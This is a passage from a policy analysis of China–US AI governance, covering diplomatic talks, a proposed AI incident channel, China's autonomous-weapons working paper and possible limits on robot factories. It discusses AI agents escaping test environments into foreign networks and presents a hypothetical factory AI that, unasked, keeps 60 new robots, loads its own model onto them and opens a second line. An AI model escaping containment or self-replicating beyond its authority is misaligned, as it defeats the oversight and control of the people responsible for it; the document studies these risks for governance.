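The timing rules out the simplest version of the first explanation. In 2024 TC260 already had a passage on AI seizing control, and in 2025 it had a principle against it. The agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as Xi's Shanghai speech, so his staff had probably begun working on the text before they could know much about the attack. The incidents did give Wang real events to point to, which earlier officials had only been able to imagine. She also spoke about three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, which fits the second explanation equally well.

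The rules for Chinese developers are the best evidence of real concern. A mandatory standard for AI agents will cost Chinese companies money and few foreigners will read it, so diplomacy alone doesn't explain why regulators would write one. A diplomatic motive does fit well with CCTV's focus on American failures and Liu's wish for Americans to disclose first. Hu openly states a related motive, writing that solid test results will increase China's influence on international rules.

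Kyle Chan offers a third reason. He thinks Beijing is more willing to discuss an agreement because China seems to be falling behind. A country in second place gains from any rule that slows the leader, whether or not it fears AI. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, accepts that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but thinks it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want a negotiated solution, especially from a weaker position. American officials have also found evidence that groups linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the best American models. China could want those models and still fear AI, just as countries have sought nuclear weapons while fearing them.

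The concern is probably real but limited. It has led to rules for agents but has not slowed model training or robot production. A Chinese duty to report incidents, of the kind Triolo describes, would be a good test of how far the concern goes, because Chinese developers would have to admit escapes of their own and Chinese officials could no longer present loss of control as something that happens in America.

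## What China has accepted or refused in talks on AI and autonomous weapons

In texts agreed with rivals, China has committed itself to little on AI, though to more than it had in early 2024. Such texts are a better guide than speeches to what a government is willing to be held to. The American and Chinese governments have taken five steps on the subject since early 2024, and none has led to a treaty.

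| Step | What the two sides agreed | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing concrete | Each side gave its own account | No second meeting |
| Peru, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' understanding | No way to verify it, and a long pause in talks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Each side announced it | Talks on AI alongside the trade talks |
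| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | White House list of outcomes, which China confirmed in part | A first session due by November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions | An American minister's television interview | No written text |

### Seven hours in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American AI safety institute, gave a long presentation on evaluating and monitoring models. The Chinese officials included Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment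 concluded that China was treating the dialogue as part of managing its relationship with Washington, while the United States was treating it as part of managing the risks of AI.

The US and Chinese governments' accounts of the talks were mostly complaints. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan) reports that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while Beijing protested against "restrictions and pressure". Chinese state radio, as relayed by 24 Chasa, also described a professional and constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance.

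Two years later, four people who attended gave a harsher account, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and had quickly turned to export controls.

This account comes from the American side, and the setting may explain part of what happened. The United States had announced new tariffs on Chinese goods that day. The Chinese foreign ministry led the delegation, and it lacks the technical staff to discuss how a model might escape control. Four months later, the TC260 committee's first framework listed AI seizing control as a risk. The Geneva talks are therefore good evidence of what Chinese diplomats cared about in May 2024, but they reveal little about what the technical bodies thought.

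The two sides did not meet again in this format, according to *落實元首共識* (2026), an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper published in the United States.

### People, not machines, decide on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that a Chinese leader has accepted in talks with the United States.

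TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a report from the news agency AFP, more accurately describes the understanding as covering only the decision to fire. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much wider commitment. Suppose an early-warning system uses AI to interpret radar signals and shows an officer a 97% likelihood of attack. The system complies with the narrower version because a person still decides whether to fire, even if the officer has four minutes and cannot check the figure. Under the wider version, the military would have to remove the AI from the radar system.

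Neither China nor the United States gave up much, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither country can inspect the other's command system. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the understanding mainly as "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. He advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

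In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the result as 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not, but it may have abstained, so the vote is only a partial check on its position.

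### The talks resume in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, a new American model, revived the subject because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it alarmed both governments. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the two sides were quietly discussing an emergency channel. After Trump visited Beijing that month, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

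The two sides described its purpose differently. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that the agenda might be broader than in 2024 and could include AI's effect on youth employment. He thought discussing American chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

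Instead, AI became part of the trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the delegations had discussed it during their economic consultations. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, said Bessent had worked on the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. He Lifeng can instruct ministries that the foreign ministry cannot, so a promise from him is more likely to be carried out. But he and Bessent were also negotiating tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a safety measure tied to a larger deal can be lost if that deal fails.

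Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week. The White House calls the dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo called it the AI intergovernmental dialogue and an "important pathway" on 28 September, and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Bessent suggested that later sessions might discuss autonomous agents that nobody can control. An American official had also raised loss of control in Geneva, where the topic got little response.

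### Whether the November round took place

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

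Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but public evidence does not show that their officials also held a session of the dialogue. Reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and VOA describe only the leaders' conversation and do not mention delegations, an agenda or an exchange of testing methods. A meeting called the US-China Political Dialogue took place in Beijing on 12 November, but *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (News, 2026) describes it as a general discussion of relations, at which a Communist Party department head spoke to American party and business representatives. Officials may have met quietly, which would be normal for a first session.

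Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. This was the main reported result, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

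Without a text of the agreement between Trump and Xi, its content depends on which of Bessent's statements one relies on. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes three versions. The broadest is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The third is that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

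Suppose a general orders 500 drones to attack an airfield, and the drones then choose their own targets. The operation satisfies the third version, because a person launched it, but would break the first, because the drones decide whom to kill. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves every recommendation on a screen without reading it.

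There is some support for Bessent's account. American delegates at a weapons conference in Geneva said that week that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian. That is a weaker claim than saying they had agreed on it. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety. None of these accounts quotes a Chinese official confirming the understanding. The Peru understanding remained a point of reference after the US presidency changed hands, but one that rests on an interview would be easier for either side to deny.

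Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that a clearer text would be useful because the pressure of war could lead commanders to rely on a machine's recommendations unless they know in advance which decisions must stay with people. The Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and the American military has the same incentive. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

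### How the incident channel might work

The channel is meant to stop a serious AI incident from turning into a confrontation. Earlier negotiations had concerned incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were still setting it up.

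A hypothetical case shows what they would need to settle. On a Friday evening, an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing gets out of its test environment and into an American hospital's computers.

1. **The company has to notice.** This can take a long time, as it did when an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health portal.
2. **The company has to tell its own government.** It will hesitate to report an embarrassing failure unless the law requires it to, and officials in Beijing cannot pass on what they do not know.
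3. **Officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough.** Paul Triolo, the technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that standard Beijing would send a notice on Friday. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. By that standard officials might wait until patients were in danger.
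4. **Somebody has to send the notice and somebody has to understand it.** Triolo thinks this would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulatory bodies. China's CnAISDA network has the right foreign contacts but no dedicated staff, so the national computer emergency centre looks like a better candidate.
5. **The Americans have to decide whether to believe it.** Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to present it as an accident.

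The channel can still be useful despite the last problem. If the notice names the company, the time of the escape and the agent's likely route, American investigators can compare these details with the hospital's records, so a false notice would risk exposing the attacker. But the same details could reveal weaknesses for others to exploit, and Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the leaders quickly, which implies that some notices need a faster route than others.

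Many real cases would also be more complicated than this one. A Brazilian company might run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented server in Germany. If its agent broke into an American network, Beijing and Washington might not know who was running it, and the developer would have no duty to monitor a copy that anyone can download. Negotiators could assign the duty to the country of the developer, the operator or the server. Choosing the operator's country would be most useful because the operator can usually stop the agent fastest, but it would leave out incidents in which the operator is in a third country.

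Both triggers would also miss some robot failures. Suppose 5,000 robots in a Chinese factory ignored every stop command for an hour before technicians cut the power. Neither trigger would apply, because nobody outside the factory was harmed and no agent entered a foreign network. Yet the operator of an American warehouse that used the same model would badly want to know about the failure. Covering such near misses would require a trigger based on how the machines behaved as well as on the damage they did. The security analyst Liu Chong had raised the same issue by asking which model behaviour should count as an incident.

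Experts do not expect the two countries to go that far soon. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of the think tank CSET would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

### Limits as a trap

Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thinks they regarded loss of control as abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

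Recent American behaviour would give officials in Beijing more reason to suspect that Washington would like any limit on AI to preserve the present order. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In the interview about the military understanding, Bessent said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead".

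But China has accepted some American proposals. The nuclear understanding applies equally to both sides, and the incident channel would require each to share information with the other. Neither would stop China from catching up. Sullivan's account is more convincing for limits on what a country may develop than for duties to notify or to keep people involved. A cap on the computing power used to train a model, for example, would restrict the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead.

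Americans also worry about traps. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind and obtains easier terms. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Barack Obama. Washington now believes both put American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, advises the Trump administration to approach AI diplomacy with realistic expectations. He also doubts that China's lag is deliberate, because leaders of its best laboratories openly complain that they lack computing power.

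### Five features of an unacceptable weapon

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for much longer than talks on AI in general. China's position in the weapons talks is the closest it has come to an official limit on what machines may physically do without human involvement. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

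China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons. The right-hand column adds ways a designer could avoid each characteristic.

| Feature | Meaning in the working paper | How a weapon could avoid it |
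|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It has enough lethal payload and the means to use it | It carries a camera or a jammer |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | An operator confirms one step |
| Impossibility of termination | Once started, nobody can stop it | It accepts an abort code |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Its software spares ambulances |
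| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Engineers freeze its software before launch |

The paper proposes a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a designer could avoid the ban by removing any one of them.

China's proposed ban would apply only to weapons that have all five features. It would not cover a drone that flies over a city for six hours, picks out people by their appearance and kills them without asking anyone, as long as its operators could call it back by radio. Even if the drone also learned new tactics as it flew and was programmed to attack everyone it saw, it would lack the third feature, that the weapon cannot be called off. This would be true even if the operators never used the radio. The ban would also not cover an ordinary anti-personnel landmine, which is lethal, works without an operator, cannot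 be called off remotely and does not distinguish a soldier from a child, because the mine does not learn.

A weapon with all five features would also have little military use, because nobody could stop it and it would attack whatever was nearby, which might include its own side. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban limited to indiscriminate weapons would mostly repeat existing law.

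*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, reports the criticism that the definition sets an extremely high threshold for legal regulation. It also says that Chinese delegates interviewed about the definition did not consider it narrow. They said rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

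Banning a weapon before armies come to depend on it is sensible, and the working paper cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. China also had reason not to ban every weapon with any one of the five features, because many ordinary missiles cannot be recalled after launch. It could instead have proposed banning weapons that are lethal, autonomous and have at least one of the other three features. That ban would cover the drone over the city but not a missile that a person aims at a particular ship. The paper leaves some room for this, since it says that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, and it encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

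The description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this would rule out any drone that flies out of radio contact and keeps attacking. But the paper also lets each country choose measures that suit its national situation, so the Chinese army would judge whether its own drones were under control.

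The two categories also leave a large gap. A drone that attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled is not "unacceptable", because it discriminates between targets, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper does not explain how states should treat weapons in this gap, which probably include most of those that worry other governments.

The paper covers only machines that kill. It excludes highly autonomous reconnaissance drones on the grounds that their autonomy raises no humanitarian concerns, and an unarmed robot that refuelled, repaired and built armed drones would also be outside the proposal. The paper describes the main purpose of military autonomy as "to reduce the dependence on human and external resources" in operations. That dependence lets people stop machines by withdrawing their labour, so the paper treats the loss of this safeguard as a benefit.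 The fifth feature comes closest to loss of control, because it describes a machine that acquires abilities nobody expected, but it matters only if the weapon also has the other four.

In September 2026 China went along with a much broader description of autonomous weapons. The convention's expert group had been working on a text for three years. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair later told the preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, so China did not block it. The concession was small, because China could say, as Turkey did for the record, that the description was without prejudice to future understandings and created no new obligations.

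### Votes and declarations

China has supported new law on autonomous weapons for years, with qualifications. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries that wanted new rules, though China wanted them "on use only". A ban on use alone would still let an army design, build and store such weapons. At a conference in 2021, China's ambassador for arms control, Li Song, called on great powers in particular to restrain their development of AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post.

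China's later statements stress procedure. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) supported a binding instrument once conditions are mature, but did not say what would make them mature. In a paper submitted a month later, China (2025) called the conventional weapons treaty "the most appropriate forum", defended making decisions by consensus and asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate military security needs.

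In October 2026 China abstained in a UN General Assembly vote on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

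The abstention fits China's preference for the Geneva treaty, under which it can veto any proposal, whereas a majority can adopt a resolution in the General Assembly. A less cynical explanation is that rules on autonomous weapons would be of little use to China without the United States and Russia, which both belong to the Geneva treaty. Until one of those two stops blocking new rules, China can appear open to a treaty without the risk of being bound by it, so it is impossible to tell from votes alone which motive explains its position.

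China has become less willing to sign broader declarations about military AI. In 2023 it endorsed a call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, but not the separate political declaration that the United States promoted that year. It declined to endorse the more detailed document at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the third summit's declaration in 2026.

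Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese analyst, Jin, who gives two reasons why both countries declined. The first is that military AI is secret, so neither side could check whether the other was complying, and each would fear being the only one to comply. The second is that the technology changes faster than the rules, and both governments saw the declaration as incomplete and non-binding. The first reason is serious and would also apply to a treaty. The objection that the declaration is non-binding is hard to reconcile with China's decision to abstain when it could have voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

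China has been more comfortable with texts that only continue a discussion. The General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on military AI arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. China was not among the five states that voted against it or the five that abstained, according to the UN press release.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the conventional weapons treaty met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers such as the European Union taking part. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations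 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

The result, reached early on 21 November, was closer to the American position on legal force and to the campaigners' position on timing. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide the instrument's legal status.

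Antena 3 lists China, along with European states and Iran, among those that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. That position is more favorable than China's abstention a month earlier, but the grouping is imprecise. It includes NATO members, yet the same report names Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. China may have meant only that it would not block a protocol.

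The two-year process will give China several chances to be more specific. It could drop the requirement for all five features, support a ban on development as well as use, or agree that suspending a weapon "at any time" means during an attack and not just before launch. Any of these changes would restrict the Chinese army, so it would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than another general endorsement of human control.

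### Offers to the rest of the world

China's multilateral proposals are aimed largely at countries without advanced AI of their own. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for respect for national sovereignty and a bigger role for developing countries, and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. The action plan that China released in Shanghai in July 2025 was longer and more practical. It covered computing infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries. It also proposed testing systems for risk, grading the risks and sharing information about threats, but set no limit on what any country may build.

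Xi himself promoted the most ambitious proposal, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, a Reuters report. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. The United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, and Trump left South Korea before the summit began.

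Competition for influence explains part of this activity. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Washington and Beijing were both courting developing countries with UN resolutions on AI. China was one of more than 110 countries that co-sponsored the American resolution. It then prepared its own on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Both resolutions were non-binding, and each let its sponsor appear as the responsible power.

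These offers still have some value for a government that fears loss of control. Poorer countries will buy Chinese robots and run Chinese models, and many will have no regulator able to test them. An organisation that spread testing methods and warnings about faulty systems could help these countries. It would mainly help to sell Chinese robots and models if it only trained officials and promoted Chinese standards. But if its rules let members ask a Chinese company for its incident records, China would be accepting a kind of outside scrutiny that it has not accepted in its talks with the United States.

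## Whether this common ground could support limits on autonomous physical capability

Chinese and Western officials use similar words about keeping AI under human control, which suggests that their governments could also agree to limit what AI-run machines do in the physical world. That inference holds only if five claims are true:

1. Both governments fear losing control of AI.
2. Machines that act without people add to the danger.
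3. A limit on such machines would reduce it.
4. Each country would be better off if both accepted the limit than if neither did.
5. Each could trust the other to comply, or would find out if it did not.

If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The odds depend heavily on the limit, though. A duty to report robot accidents could remain viable despite doubts that would rule out a cap on factories.

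### Shared fear, and what robots add to it

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The declaration lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most advanced AI, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

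Washington's support is more doubtful. In September Trump called the growing concern over AI a "hoax", although the newest models had alarmed parts of his administration enough that they supported a loose federal framework for releasing them, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the two governments could support the same text for different reasons, for example if it addressed both an American general's worry about Chinese drone factories and a Chinese regulator's worry about runaway agents.

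Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the science ministry's robot guidelines, told Science and Technology Daily that mistakes are more serious in robots because the physical world does not tolerate errors. Engineers may be able to roll back an algorithm's mistake in software, but a robot's mistake can be an irreversible physical act.

Gong's point is about accidents. Chinese officials have not publicly said that robots could end AI's dependence on people for its upkeep, so they may agree that robots are dangerous without seeing a reason to limit robot factories.

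Growth in robot numbers could be fast once it started. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000 and estimates that robots could earn enough to double their number in six months if their owners reinvested all the returns. Starting from 100,000 robots, that would mean 1.6 million after two years and about 100 million after five. Mines, chip plants and power stations would probably not keep up for long, and today's humanoids are far from productive enough to earn such returns. Still, governments that waited for the doubling to begin would have little time to negotiate.

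### Whether a limit would reduce the danger

The most obvious limit, a cap on the number of robots, may be the wrong one, because robots could become self-sustaining without becoming numerous. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models a population of humanoid robots that ordinary factories build at first and that later help build more. In one of the model's four regimes, the androids make enough new ones to replace their losses, but their number levels off.

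A useful limit on autonomous physical capability would have to apply to the production chain. If China and the United States each capped their robots at 10 million, a group of 5,000 that mined its own metal, made its own chips and replaced its own losses would be far below the cap, yet people could no longer stop it by refusing to work. Nine million delivery robots built by human workers would nearly reach the cap but add little to that danger.

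A limit would also have to cover unmanned plants that Chinese and American companies own in other countries. Otherwise, companies could avoid it by putting their plants in a third country.

### Whether both sides would gain

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when the United States and China would keep to a voluntary pause in frontier AI. Under the model's assumptions, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing either country's share of strategic control. Both countries gain and could use some of that gain for verification, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly. When the two are evenly matched, the agreement holds only if a country that cheated would need a long lead to win a decisive advantage.

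The same reasoning applies to factories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unmanned robot factories are worth 4 points to the country that builds them, and that the added risk from each country's factories takes 3 points from both countries. If neither builds, both score 0. If both build, each scores −2, so both would prefer an agreement not to build. But if only one builds, it scores 1 and the other scores −3, so each is tempted to cheat.

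If the factories are instead worth 7 points, each country scores 1 when both build. That is better than restraint, so neither has a reason to sign an agreement. The same is true if the factories are worth 4 points but officials put the added risk at only 1. China could easily be in either position, because it badly wants the robots and may see little added risk.

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so a cap at the same number for China and the United States would restrict China first. A freeze at today's shares would keep the United States far behind. Beijing could see the equal cap as a trap, which is how Sullivan thinks Chinese officials view American limits in general, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept the freeze. In principle, the United States could accept limits on training AI models in exchange for Chinese limits on robot factories. That would be a fairer bargain,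 but negotiators would have to solve two very difficult verification problems.

### Whether each side could check the other

Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns computer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of the methods, relies on a single analysis for the claim that states can detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The overview does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after one side catches the other cheating.

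Robot factories would be harder to find than large data centres. The motors, bearings and batteries in a robot also go into cars and washing machines, and from a satellite a robot plant may look like any other plant. Inspectors could count the staff, but a manager could bring in extra workers for the day. What the robots can do without people depends partly on their software, which may change after the inspectors leave.

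Other agreements need much less inspection. A country may detect attacks on its own networks without anyone's permission, and anyone who buys a robot can test whether it stops on command. American companies can't start selling Chinese humanoids, but a laboratory in Germany or Singapore could test them and publish the results.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that countries which don't yet trust each other enough to allow inspections start by exchanging information, such as the locations of major data centres and updates on what their AI systems can do. For robots, the equivalent would be a list of the plants that run without staff. MIIT already asks provinces and state companies how many robots they will use, so China could easily add a question about unstaffed plants, but sharing the answers abroad would be difficult.

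### Five possible agreements

| Agreement | Chinese text that supports it | What the text lacks | Cost to each side | Hardest compliance question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious robot incidents | September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents | Robots, and a definition of "incident" | China admits faults in a major export; the United States reveals weak points in its industry | Would anyone outside learn of a failure that stayed inside one factory? |
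| Common stop and authorisation requirements for highly autonomous robots | Science ministry's robot guidelines | Legal force, and a test for robots that keep learning | Chinese makers pay for most of the testing; the United States accepts rules that Chinese companies helped to shape | Does the stop function still work after the next software update? |
| Ban on AI-directed replication, including hardware | Beijing red line on replication, and TC260's warnings | A government's signature, and any mention of factories | China gives up a use of its supply chain; the United States gives up a way to catch up | Did the AI system decide to build, or did a manager? |
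| Limits on autonomous weapons | China's 2022 working paper | Weapons with fewer than all five features | Both give up speed in battle | Can the weapon choose targets once it loses radio contact? |
| Caps on unmanned factories or robot numbers | None; the nearest is the code for each robot | Any limit at all | China gives up growth and replacement workers; the United States may stay behind for good | How many people make a factory "manned", and who counts them? |

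Incident notices are the easiest to add, because a channel for them already exists on paper. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the September summit includes this channel.

A short clause on robots could, for example, require each government to tell the other within three days if 100 or more robots running the same model ignored a stop command, wherever that happened. Liu Chong's proposed scale of responses could include a level for this. Such a notice would be easier to believe than one about a break-in by an AI agent, because robots that fail inside their owner's factory give the other government little reason to suspect an attack.

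*ARC* (2026) offers a useful structure for stop requirements. It criticises treating a robot's ability to do something as permission to do it. Under the proposal, evaluators first test whether the AI model respects physical safety limits, then an independent body certifies the robot, and finally someone authorises it for a specific site. China and the United States could recognise each other's test results and still decide separately which robots may enter a given site, such as a chlorine plant.

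The tests should include the operators. Li Tao of Nankai University, explaining the Chinese guidelines in Science and Technology Daily, said that supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. Testers could check this by asking ten operators, without warning, to stop a robot mid-task. If only eight succeeded, the testers would have found a problem that they would miss by testing the stop button alone.

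### A factory that builds its own workers

A hypothetical company in Chongqing makes warehouse robots. An AI system schedules the work, orders the parts and directs 400 robots, which assemble 20 new ones a day. Nobody works on the factory floor, but an engineer in another city can stop the line. Customers install their own software on the robots they buy.

In the third month the AI system calculates that it will miss its production target. Without being asked, it keeps 60 of the new robots, loads its own model onto them and opens a second line. The engineer sees output rising and finds no reason to intervene.

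| Existing text | Before the second line | After the second line |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit near people | No breach | No breach, because nobody is there |
| Draft rules on robot codes | No breach | Possibly none, because the rules cover robots that leave a factory |
| Science ministry's guidelines | Probably no breach, because the engineer can stop the line | Breach, if the guidelines apply |
| May 2026 policy on AI agents | No breach | Probably a breach, because no user made the final decision |
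| Beijing red line on replication | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Understandings on nuclear weapons and military AI | No breach | No breach |
| China's paper on autonomous weapons | No breach | No breach, even if the robots carried guns, as long as someone could stop them |
| US-China incident channel | No notice needed | Probably no notice needed, because nothing crossed a border |

The second line most clearly violates the Beijing red line, which is not binding. The science ministry's guidelines may not apply, because they cover research and development, and a company that only runs a factory may not count as a developer. Ordinary laws on property and workplace safety would still apply, and the owner would presumably act once somebody noticed that 60 robots were missing.

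The stage before the plant's second line is at least as important, because the company had already removed every worker without breaking any rule. Both stages would fall under a clause that no AI system may run a plant that makes robots, chips or generators unless people have shown that they can run the plant, or keep it shut, without that system.

An annual drill could test this. The company would switch off the AI system for a week while its staff ran the plant by hand or kept it closed, and foreign inspectors could watch. A week is about 2% of the year's output, a small loss compared with that from a cap. But a company could keep one trained crew and send it from plant to plant. Closing a chip factory for a week could ruin the chips in production, so those plants would need a gentler test. People who can run each plant separately may not be able to run the whole supply chain at once.

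### Research on where rivals can cooperate

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents that governments, companies and legal scholars had written for domestic audiences. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two team members then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

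They found at least moderate overlap on every category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on unreliable systems and on users who lack information about the AI they deal with. The countries agreed less on what to do. Overlap was strong only for bringing different groups together and for using AI to improve safety, and it was weak for disclosing information and for restricting inputs such as data and computing power.

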